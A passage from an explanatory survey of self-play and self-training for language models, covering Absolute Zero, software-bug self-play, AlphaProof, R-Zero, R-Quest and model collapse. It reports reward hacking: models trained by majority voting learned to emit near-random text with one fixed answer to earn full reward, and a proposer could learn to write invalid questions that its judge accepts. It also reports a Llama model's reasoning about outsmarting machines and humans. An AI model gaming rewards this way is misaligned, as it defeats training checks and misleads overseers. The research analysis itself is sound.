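Zhao and colleagues tested the method on versions of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open models, that had extra pretraining on code. Average scores on coding and maths tests rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion, and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. The two larger models both started at about 40, so the bigger one improved more with the same training method.

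Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter coder model averaged 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated tasks. The earlier model had trained on 57,000 maths questions and remained ahead in maths, by 41.6 to 39.1. It had also started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 instead of the coder version, which makes Absolute Zero's overall lead less impressive. When Absolute Zero started from the ordinary version too, it averaged 46.8, against the earlier model's 48.6. The tasks Absolute Zero generated for itself therefore seem to have been about as good as human-curated ones, which is remarkable for a system whose only external check was Python.

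The method produced a smaller gain for Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta. The model improved by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-curated questions. Its reasoning was also occasionally disturbing, and in one example it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and left its cause to future work.

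A few strange passages expose a gap in the training signal, though they don't establish that the model had such an aim. Python checks only the answer, so when the answer is right, training reinforces the whole response, including any alarming remarks in the reasoning. Someone had to read the reasoning to notice the problem, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a system that writes its own tasks still needs oversight.

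### Learning from real software

Absolute Zero can explore only what follows from Python and what the model already knows. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a person with only a Python interpreter, who could learn every detail of the language but not the knowledge contained in real software projects. The paper's own system therefore runs self-play inside real projects. It was developed largely at Meta and published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

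The proposer explores a project's code, works out how to run its tests, and introduces a bug. It then weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. A program confirms that the bug makes previously passing tests fail and that every altered file contributes to it. The solver receives the broken code and the test changes that would expose the bug, and has to make all the tests pass.

The system blocks two obvious ways to cheat. It restores the original test files before grading, so the solver gains nothing by editing them, and it deletes the project's history, where the solver could have looked up the correct code. When a repair fails, the system can use the resulting code as a new bug for the solver to fix. These bugs are more like the mistakes a working programmer makes.

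Through self-play, a model with 32 billion parameters gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained a comparison model in the same projects, using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model stayed ahead of it throughout training, even though both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and self-play had never described a bug that way. This result is stronger evidence than Absolute Zero's that machine-written tasks can replace human-written ones, because the two models had the same starting point and trained in the same projects.

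The projects and much of the verifier came from people, though. The system only accepts test files that already exist in the original project, so in practice the solver has to satisfy tests that the project's developers chose to keep. The researchers' instructions also mattered. When they just asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial changes to a single line. It did better when they told it to remove substantial pieces of code, and best when they also had it undo changes from the project's history, which developers had thought worth making.

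As with Absolute Zero, rewarding the proposer for the right level of difficulty made almost no difference. Continuing to generate bugs as the model changed worked better than training only on a fixed collection from earlier runs.

### Turning one million problems into 80 million

AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, took on the kind of problem that DeepSeek had left out. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language with software that checks every logical step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 individual steps in human-written proofs. It then learned much as AlphaZero had, by searching for proofs and training on what it found.

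A Go program can start every game from an empty board, but a program that proves theorems needs a supply of different statements, and people have written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about 1 million human problems into about 80 million formal statements. An unfaithful translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever statement resulted and Lean could check the attempt. There was about one human problem for every 80 formal statements, which is close to the 1% that Sutskever proposed, but all 80 million statements came from those human problems.

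At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. DeepMind's entry, which also included a separate system for geometry, scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days.

During those days AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve, such as simpler or more general versions. Another model had written the variants, and Lean accepted only valid proofs. On past Olympiad problems, this kind of training raised the share solved from 43.7% to 58.3%, using roughly 1,000 times the computing power. Hubert and colleagues are cautious about extending this result to research mathematics. Competition problems use a fixed stock of known concepts, while research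 mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which are interesting, which Lean can't check.

### Does this training add ability?

A model's score on a single attempt can rise because it solves problems that used to be beyond it, or because it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. One way to tell the difference is to allow many attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them succeeds. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

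1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but reduces the second to zero. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. Over 200 attempts, however, the base model almost always solves both problems at least once, for an average of 99%, while the trained model averages 50% because it never solves the harder one.

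Yue and colleagues applied this kind of test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2025. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, they argued that such training mainly helps a model find answers in fewer attempts and adds little real reasoning ability. Chae and colleagues then ran the test on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coder models. The trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts but worse when given many. The deficit with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the result is only weak evidence that self-play destroys ability, and it gives no sign that self-play creates any.

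Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the base model's reasoning capacity limits what self-play can achieve. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's own outputs more likely, so it can't reinforce a solution that the model has no chance of producing. Having the model write its own tasks doesn't change that.

This argument is correct but proves less than it seems to. A language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability, so very few solutions are strictly impossible for it. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could likewise have played a brilliant game by luck. In that sense self-play only made existing possibilities more likely, yet nobody would say that the untrained network could play Go. In practice, progress depends on whether training can proceed in stages, with success on easier problems bringing harder ones within reach.

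AlphaProof provides some evidence that long training runs can do more than reduce the number of attempts a model needs. After training for the equivalent of 80,000 days on one chip, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. If training had only reduced the number of attempts needed, extra search should have let the earlier versions catch up. The result may not carry over to models that reason in ordinary language, because AlphaProof has Lean to check each step, not only the final answer. The small models that Chae and colleagues tested may also be a poor guide to what longer training can do.

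Longer training may not be enough, however. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's choices became less varied as training went on, as they do in other reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A model that tries fewer alternatives is less likely to find something new. Guo and colleagues believe that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

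For a person using the model, greater reliability may be all that counts. The woman asking about warfarin gets one reply and can't pick the best of 200. For successive models, the dispute matters more, because a method that only makes existing ability reliable will eventually run out of things to improve. It would then fall to new text, new tasks or a new kind of verifier to supply the rest. People supplied text and at least part of the verifier for every one of these systems, but the tasks they supplied ranged from about a million problems for AlphaProof to one tiny program for Absolute Zero:

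| System | Text and examples | Tasks | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Web pages and e-books for pretraining | Exam and competition questions, among others | Reference answers, code tests and format rules |
| R1 | The same, plus annotators' rewritten reasoning and examples of general tasks | The same, plus general requests from users and public datasets | The same, plus guidelines for the reward models |
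| Absolute Zero | The text behind Qwen and Llama | One tiny program and three types of task | Python, and rules for which programs to accept |
| Self-play on software | The text and examples behind Meta's coding model | Real software projects, and instructions for making bugs | The projects' own tests, and rules for a valid bug |
| AlphaProof | Code and mathematical text, and about 300,000 steps from human proofs | About 1 million problems, and hand translations for the 2024 Olympiad | Lean and its library of definitions and theorems |

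## What happens when the model also marks its own answers?

Absolute Zero wrote its own tasks, but Python still computed the true answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed that check as well. It puts the same question to a model several times and treats the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. It uses no answer key, tests or proof checker.

A model that marks its own answers can still improve. R1-Zero scored higher on AIME 2024 when its answer to each question was the most common one from several attempts, because wrong attempts tend to give different answers while right ones agree. The most common answer can therefore be more accurate than a single attempt, and training on it can bring single attempts closer to that accuracy. This is one form of the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing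 them.

### Voting on problems that people wrote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested voting by itself on existing maths problems. A Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. A comparison run used the true answers instead. With two of the three collections of training problems, the two methods did about equally well on new competition problems, and at their best both roughly doubled the original model's score.

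The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly harder problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, the run with voting kept pace with the run with true answers. Then its accuracy collapsed just as its reward shot up, while the other run kept improving. The model trained by voting had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This earned full reward under the voting rule because all 32 of its answers agreed.

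The habit can develop while the reasoning is still sound. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reproduces two responses from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of voting on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. For a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0, and both responses earned the full reward.

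Voting can also go wrong without any such trick. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. The answer is 60, but it's easy to add 50 and 20 and forget that this counts the multiples of 10 twice. If nine attempts out of ten give 70 and one gives 60, the pseudo-label is 70. Under the formula used for R1-Zero, each wrong answer then gets an advantage of +0.33 and the right one gets −3, so training makes the mistake more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training of this kind drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. The proof covers one question at a time, though, and practice on other problems might still correct the mistake.

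Shafayat and colleagues found that they could prevent the collapse by holding back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with true answers, and stopping training when the model's accuracy on them peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on the other tests. The answers weren't used in training, but someone still had to supply them.

Other remedies didn't need true answers. One took all the pseudo-labels from the original model, which can't drift towards a single reply because it doesn't change. This gave similar scores and much steadier training. Another trained only on the one-third of problems where the votes agreed most, which prevented the collapse through three passes over the data. Both probably limit how much the model can improve, because they rely on what the original model could already do fairly well.

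### Writing the questions as well

R-Zero has no stock of problems to vote on. It starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver. The researchers' prompt tells the proposer to act as an expert setter of competition problems and to aim for ones that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver then answers each question ten times. If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

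1 − 2|p − 1/2|

| Answers that agree | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 |

The reward is highest when half of the solver's answers to a question agree, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the question is at the edge of the solver's ability. They subtract a penalty if the question is worded like others in the same batch. After some training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains to match the pseudo-labels for these questions, and the next round begins.

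This filter would discard the counting problem if nine of the ten attempts gave 70. If six gave 70 and four gave the correct answer, 60, it would keep the problem. The proposer would then earn 0.8, and training would push the solver towards 70, with an advantage of +0.82 for each wrong answer and −1.22 for each right one. Absolute Zero would have rewarded 60 instead, because Python would have computed the answer.

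Huang and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers are short and definite enough to compare. Ten replies to the woman taking warfarin would all be worded differently, so no reply would get more votes than another.

Over three rounds, R-Zero raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven maths benchmarks. Absolute Zero raised the same model's score to only 46.4 on the same tests. R-Zero did better even though it had no external check on its answers and Absolute Zero used Python to check them. However, R-Zero was trained on maths, while Absolute Zero was trained on programming.

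In the fourth round, R-Zero's average fell to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had peaked after a single round. Huang and colleagues found that performance eventually declined at every model size they tested, though later in larger models.

One reason is that the votes became less reliable. VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels, judged against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The proposer was learning to write harder questions, as intended, and the solver got more of them wrong.

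### Hard questions and broken ones

A solver's answers to a question can disagree because the question is hard, or because the question leaves out a condition and each attempt assumes a different one. R-Zero's reward is the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to catch many faulty questions, reasoning that very low agreement often indicates a fault.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Questioning the Questions*. The team, which included R-Zero's lead author, reran R-Zero and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assess 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Among the fifth-round questions that the filter had kept, it was 27.64%. The filter made the problem worse, probably because it rejects clear and easy questions, whose answers are nearly unanimous, but keeps contradictory ones, whose answers vary.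 In a larger set of faulty questions, more than half either contradicted themselves or had no solution.

When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, R-Zero's maths average fell from 49.1 to 47.4. The solver learns little from questions that are too easy, even when they are valid.

The questions had also become repetitive. In a sample of 200 that passed the filter in round five, three types of question made up 59.5%. R-Zero's penalty missed much of this repetition because it compares wording, and the proposer could change the phrasing or the numbers and keep the same exercise. The most common type was spread over 22 groups. The penalty equals a group's share of the batch, so if one type filled 30% of a batch, each question would receive a penalty of 0.30 as part of one group, but only about 0.014 if the type were split into 22 equal groups.

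To test whether faulty questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each, 766 of them valid and shared by both sets. The first set also had 507 invalid questions. The second had the same 507 after GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them, with instructions to keep the topic and change the difficulty as little as possible. The two solvers did about equally well early on, but the one trained on repaired questions finished at 49.91 and the other at 46.54. The untrained model scored 46.17, so training on the set with 40% faulty questions had raised the score by only 0.37 points by the end.

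This is the best evidence on what causes the decline, because the two runs differed only in those 507 questions. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of validity, since the much stronger model that rewrote the questions may have improved them in other ways too.

### Fifteen rounds, and a warning sign

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report the same rise and fall after repeatedly training two Qwen maths models on the models' own pseudo-labels. The smaller model's average rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating in the labels.

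Wrong labels may not be necessary for a decline, however. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose, levelled off and fell in every case. These are four of the runs:

| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 42.99% (round 4) | 28.93% |
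| Absolute Zero | 48.27% (round 9) | 41.58% |
| R-Zero | 48.74% (round 9) | 44.32% |
| R-Diverse, which penalises repeated reasoning | 49.91% (round 8) | 45.47% |

The basic loop peaked first and fell furthest. The paper's opening analysis identifies this loop as R-Zero, but the appendix describes it as a separate system that marked answers against the correct ones. If the appendix is right, a model can get worse when trained on its own data even when the marking is accurate.

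In this run, the basic loop also eventually reduced the variety of the model's correct solutions. At its peak, the model solved 75.4% of 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, but by round 15 it solved only 55.6%. The average number of different correct solutions it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

Wang and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no answer key. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how hard the next round's text is for it to predict:

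information gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gives each token, so it is high for unexpected text. If the average loss is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero means the new round's text is much like the last round's. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

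Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, against 39.01% for training to round 15. Deciding when to stop by checking accuracy on held-out problems with known answers gave 47.01%. A developer without an answer key could therefore get most of the benefit of having one when deciding when to stop. But the measure only detects novelty, and new nonsense is also hard to predict, so a high gain doesn't show that the model is learning anything true.

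Stopping early keeps the best model but doesn't improve it. To go further, Wang and colleagues brought in questions from public maths collections, without their solutions, and let the model mark its own answers as before. Its average score on seven maths benchmarks rose by another 2.12 points.

### Ten rounds without a collapse

Li and colleagues designed R-Quest to deal with the faults they had found in R-Zero. Before self-training begins, the solver learns to answer valid questions and to reply "INVALID" to broken ones. It practises on 1,943 questions from earlier R-Zero runs, which GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled. The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer or a justified rejection and loses half a point for rejecting a valid question, so it can't do well by rejecting everything.

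In each round after that, the solver responds to every new question nine times. If more than half of its responses are "INVALID", the proposer gets a negative reward. A frozen copy of the original model also compares the question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same exercise. A question passes this second check about 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, but only 6% of the time if it makes up 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons made the questions more varied but the solver worse, perhaps because it also eliminated harder versions of familiar exercises.

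After ten rounds, R-Quest averaged 51.92 on the seven maths benchmarks, 5.75 points above the base model, while R-Zero fell to 34.60, 11.57 points below the base model. This was R-Quest's highest score, but it had already reached 51.64 within the first five rounds, so the last five added only 0.28. Li and colleagues prevented the collapse, but it is much less clear that they produced steady improvement.

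The new validity check mattered more than the new repetition check. The model still collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but without the repetition check it declined only mildly and continued to outperform the base model.

Faulty questions can't account for all of R-Zero's decline, though. By round ten, the share of its questions that were valid had recovered to 49.0%, but its score was far lower than in round five. By then, even on valid questions, the answer with the most votes was right only 2.06% of the time, compared with 54.69% for R-Quest. Bad questions and bad answers probably make each other worse, since a solver trained on nonsense produces worse labels for the next round.

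R-Quest's success depended on outside information. It learned what makes a question valid from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, and people had reviewed some of the doubtful cases. The labelled questions also made up 10% of the solver's training data in every later round. R-Quest is therefore not a closed loop, in which no information about the target would enter from outside the model after the start.

The initial lesson raised the average by only 0.9 points, so most of the improvement came from the self-training that followed. A small amount of outside judgment seems to have made a much larger amount of self-generated practice usable. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this judgment had to come from a stronger model. A few mathematicians could have labelled 1,943 questions by hand, and R-Few, a related system, uses a small share of human examples instead.

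Documents can also supply outside information. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver start from the same model, but the solver can use a search tool. The proposer writes questions that may take several searches to answer, and gets less reward for simple ones as the solver improves. The system needs no new human-written questions or answers, but it still depends on what the search tool can find.

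Sample tasks can help models write more varied requests. Yu and colleagues compared the requests that models wrote with and without sample tasks, using a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. The best model without sample tasks scored 12.0. Prompting with a pool of 175 sample tasks raised the score to 29.1, higher than the pool's own score of 20.0.

### How much weight the results can bear

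The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues found that larger models decline later, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, over four rounds. Their finding could mean that a leading developer's model would keep improving for much longer, or only that it would take longer to fail.

The size of the gains is uncertain too. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report that R-Zero's best average on the 4-billion-parameter model was about 49.1. But Huang's team measured the untrained model at 42.6, which makes the gain 6.5 points, while Li's team measured it at 46.2, which makes the gain less than 3. Differences in how researchers run the same tests can evidently be as large as the gains they are trying to measure.

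The number of rounds before the decline also varies. R-Zero peaked in round three in both of those studies but in round nine in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used different training settings and reported accuracy on a single benchmark.

Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies that traced gains in this kind of training to rewards unrelated to correctness, or to test questions that had leaked into the training data. It treats the question of when training without labels works as unsettled. Most of the experiments described here used Qwen models and well-known maths benchmarks, so they do little to rule out these explanations. Tests on other model families help somewhat. For example, R-Quest also improved a model derived from Meta's Llama by 5.8 points over five rounds.

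GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the questions used to teach R-Quest what makes a question valid, then judged the questions R-Quest wrote, and rated at least 94.5% of them valid from round four onwards. A proposer that had only learned to write invalid questions that GPT-5.6 Sol accepts would also have scored well. Ziegler and colleagues warned of the same risk with human raters. The benchmark scores are more trustworthy than this validity rate, because another model only had to decide whether R-Quest's answers matched existing ones.

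Finally, almost all of this work concerns mathematics, where a developer could usually have used an answer key or a checker instead. R-Quest improved on programming and general reasoning tests after practising only maths, but those tests also have definite answers. Yu and colleagues surveyed research on self-play for language models and found it concentrated in fields where a program can check the result. Voting would be most valuable in fields where a program can't, but it has been tested least there.

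## Must a loop without outside information stop improving?

R-Zero's decline had specific causes, such as broken questions and wrong votes, which better engineering might remove. A more general argument is that no engineering can keep such a loop improving forever, because a model can't give itself information it doesn't have. The argument is based on a theorem called the data processing inequality.

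### The data processing inequality

Information theory uses bits to measure how much one thing reveals about another, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a new blood thinner is dangerous with exactly one of four painkillers, each equally likely. Identifying that painkiller takes two bits. If a model's training text rules out two of the four, the model has one bit. It could write a million practice questions about the drug, answer them and train on the answers, but it would still have no basis for choosing between the remaining two.

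Wang and colleagues put this argument into symbols in their study of self-training. Let X be the target, meaning whatever the model is supposed to learn, P(t) the model after round t, and Q(t) the data it then writes. Training on Q(t) turns P(t) into P(t+1). If I(A; B) is the information that A holds about B, then

I(P(t+1); X) ≤ I(P(t), Q(t); X) = I(P(t); X)

The first step is the data processing inequality, which holds that the result of a computation can't contain more information about X than its inputs did. The second step is an equality because the model wrote Q(t) using only what it already held and random numbers unrelated to X. So information about the target can't rise from one round to the next.

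The proof assumes a closed loop, so it no longer applies if even one true answer, test result or new document about X enters the loop. As long as the loop stays closed, the conclusion applies to every method of writing data and every method of training on it.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and gives an example. The researchers trained a judge model to infer the standards for a conversation from the conversation itself, with no outside criteria to check them against. Its standards drifted, so its judgements got worse even though the outputs it was judging stayed the same.

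The inequality only sets an upper limit. A model that kept all its information forever would satisfy it too, so the inequality doesn't predict such a decline or R-Zero's.

### Why Go programs could still improve

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, played by fixed rules, and became superhuman at Go. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, as a paradox. The rules and the training algorithm both have short descriptions, so by the standard measures of information the trained network has learned little or nothing.

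The theorem still holds because its definition of information ignores the computation needed to work something out. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every Go position from the rules. By this definition, a beginner who knows the rules has no uncertainty about best play, just like a perfect player. The inequality holds for both, but it doesn't measure the difference in their skill.

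Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple example of how work can make information usable without adding any. A list of n entries contains a single 1, and the rest are zeros. The list fixes the position of the 1, but someone who has looked at only b entries knows, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

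bits about where it is. For a list of eight entries, that is 0 bits at the start, 2 bits after four entries and all 3 bits after seven. The list is the same throughout.

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase it. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and shapes appear that move and collide in predictable ways. An observer who can't simulate every cell does better by learning how these shapes behave, even though the shapes aren't written into the rules. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and that this structure may not be useful for a particular task.

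This reply works when a model has the premises and only needs to work out their consequences. Theorems follow from axioms, and a program's output follows from its code and input. But the danger of combining a new drug with a particular painkiller may not follow from anything anyone has written. If it doesn't, somebody or something has to observe what happens to patients who take both.

A model's premises can also be wrong. AlphaGo Zero's rules ran in a separate program, so Zenil and colleagues don't count this kind of self-play as a closed loop. A language model could instead play Go against itself from its memory of the rules, and in principle improve a great deal. But if it misremembered how captures work, it would become an expert at a different game, and nothing inside the loop would reveal the mistake.

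So a closed loop must eventually stop improving, but the theorem doesn't show when. In Go, the gap between knowing the rules and playing well turned out to be enormous. Nobody knows how much more a model trained on a large part of the internet could work out from that data.

### What repeated copying does to a model

In practice, a loop can also lose information. Suppose adult heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance of 100). We measure 100 people and fit a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. We then discard the measurements, draw 100 new heights from the fitted distribution, fit another distribution to those, and repeat.

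Each fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small, by an average of 1% with 100 samples:

expected variance after n generations = 100 × 0.99ⁿ

After 100 generations, the average variance is about 37 cm², a standard deviation of 6 cm. The mean also drifts, typically by about 8 cm. Most runs end with less variance than the average, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. In about half of all runs, less than 13% of the original variance is left.

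Extreme values are affected most. In the original population, about 1 person in 740 is taller than two metres. If the standard deviation fell to 6 cm and the mean stayed the same, about 1 in 3 million would be.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of degeneration model collapse. A model first loses the rare cases, and later it may bear little resemblance to the original data. They prove a version of the result in which each fit corrects for the 1% bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any given run still shrinks towards zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because the variance becomes huge in increasingly rare runs. Finite samples are the main cause of collapse, but a model that can't represent the data properly, or a training procedure that fits it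 badly, can add errors.

The researchers also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. Each generation wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage in the training set, and the next generation trained on the results. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text with none of the original data raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss in performance was minor.

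Given a passage on medieval church building, the original model continued with more about churches, though not very accurately. Given the same passage, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

These models were only learning to imitate their predecessors. Zenil and colleagues point out that, even with unlimited samples, the best possible result of imitation is an exact copy. Sampling errors can make the copy differ from the original, but there is no reason to expect them to improve it.

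### Keeping the old data

The experiment with heights discards the original measurements after the first fit, but a developer would normally keep them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to everything collected so far. For a simple linear model, it calculates the exact error when data accumulates, as earlier work had done for replacement. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

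| Training data for generation n | Error | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's output only | n | 100 |
| The previous model's output only, but n times as much | Roughly 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | About 5 |
| The original data and every model's output | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.63 |

The sum in the last row never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The output added in generation n makes up 1/n of the accumulated data, so its random errors shift the fit by only 1/n as much. Because the error is a squared distance, that generation's contribution to it shrinks to 1/n². Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on. The middle row shows that a larger dataset slows the damage, but without the original data the error still grows without limit.

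Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model-generated ones made every later model worse at predicting real stories, while adding the generated stories to the existing data kept performance level or improved it slightly. A model that generates the shapes of molecules also held steady over eight generations when the data accumulated. The error of a model that generates faces still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

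GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, the dataset that Gerstgrasser and colleagues call real data. The stories prevented collapse even though no person wrote them, because they came from outside the loop and stayed the same. The GPT models had, however, been trained on text that people supplied.

In the linear model, the error is smallest in the first generation and rises slowly after that, but stays within the bound. Keeping the old data therefore avoids collapse by preserving what the first model learned, but doesn't add to it.

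Zenil and colleagues ask how much outside data a loop needs. In their simplest model, each generation is a blend of its predecessor and the true distribution. If the true distribution makes up 1% of every blend, 37% of the initial error remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. The error still disappears if this share shrinks towards zero slowly enough, as it does with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and half of the error never disappears. This suggests that a small human contribution could suffice, but the model assumes that every generation can blend in the true distribution perfectly.

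Later theory broadly agrees that a loop needs outside information to stay stable. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) concludes that a steady inflow of variety from an external source is necessary for long-term stability, and almost sufficient. However, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive learners trained on generated data can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset instead of degenerating. Its networks are much simpler than language models, and the paper acknowledges that the theory has yet to be extended to more realistic ones.

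A more speculative idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested in the 1940s that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that language models face a similar threshold, which depends on how well they can simulate and evaluate their own workings. They don't think current models have crossed it. The idea is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of a language model's complexity. Even a more complex successor would still need a source of information about which painkiller was dangerous.

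### Choosing which answers to learn from

Collapse results from copying everything. The self-training systems that do improve are selective, and the generation-verification gap measures how much a model can gain from its own selection. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as

gap = accuracy of the answers after filtering − accuracy of the original answers

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. The model then checks them, keeping 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 22 points over the original 60%. Training on the kept answers can bring the model's accuracy close to 82%. If the model kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, its accuracy would stay at 60%.

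Whether a second round helps depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. If it accepted a random 30% of them each time, accuracy would rise to 93% in the second round and 98% in the third. But if it always made the same decision about the same answer, then after one round of training the model would mostly write answers that the verifier accepts. Filtering would then keep nearly all of them, including the wrong ones, and accuracy would stay at about 82%.

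Song and colleagues' results look more like the second case. They repeatedly trained Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on primary-school maths problems, using the models' own verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in small and large models. Some of the first-round gain came only from learning the required answer format. After several rounds, the models were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, possibly because they had rejected unusual but correct answers.

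These were 2024 models with a simple filter, and some self-training systems have since lasted up to nine rounds before declining. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on the number of rounds, because a verifier can only remove the mistakes it recognises.

The size of the gap also depends on the task:

| Task | Largest Qwen2 model's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 41.5% | Less than 1 point |
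| Small Sudoku puzzles | 8.8% | 17 points |

A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, so the large model could filter its own attempts effectively. The smaller models couldn't, because even checking a grid takes some reasoning. If a model doesn't know the answer to a factual question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and can't look it up, it usually can't recognise the right answer either. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions at any model size.

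### Sharpening what a model already knows

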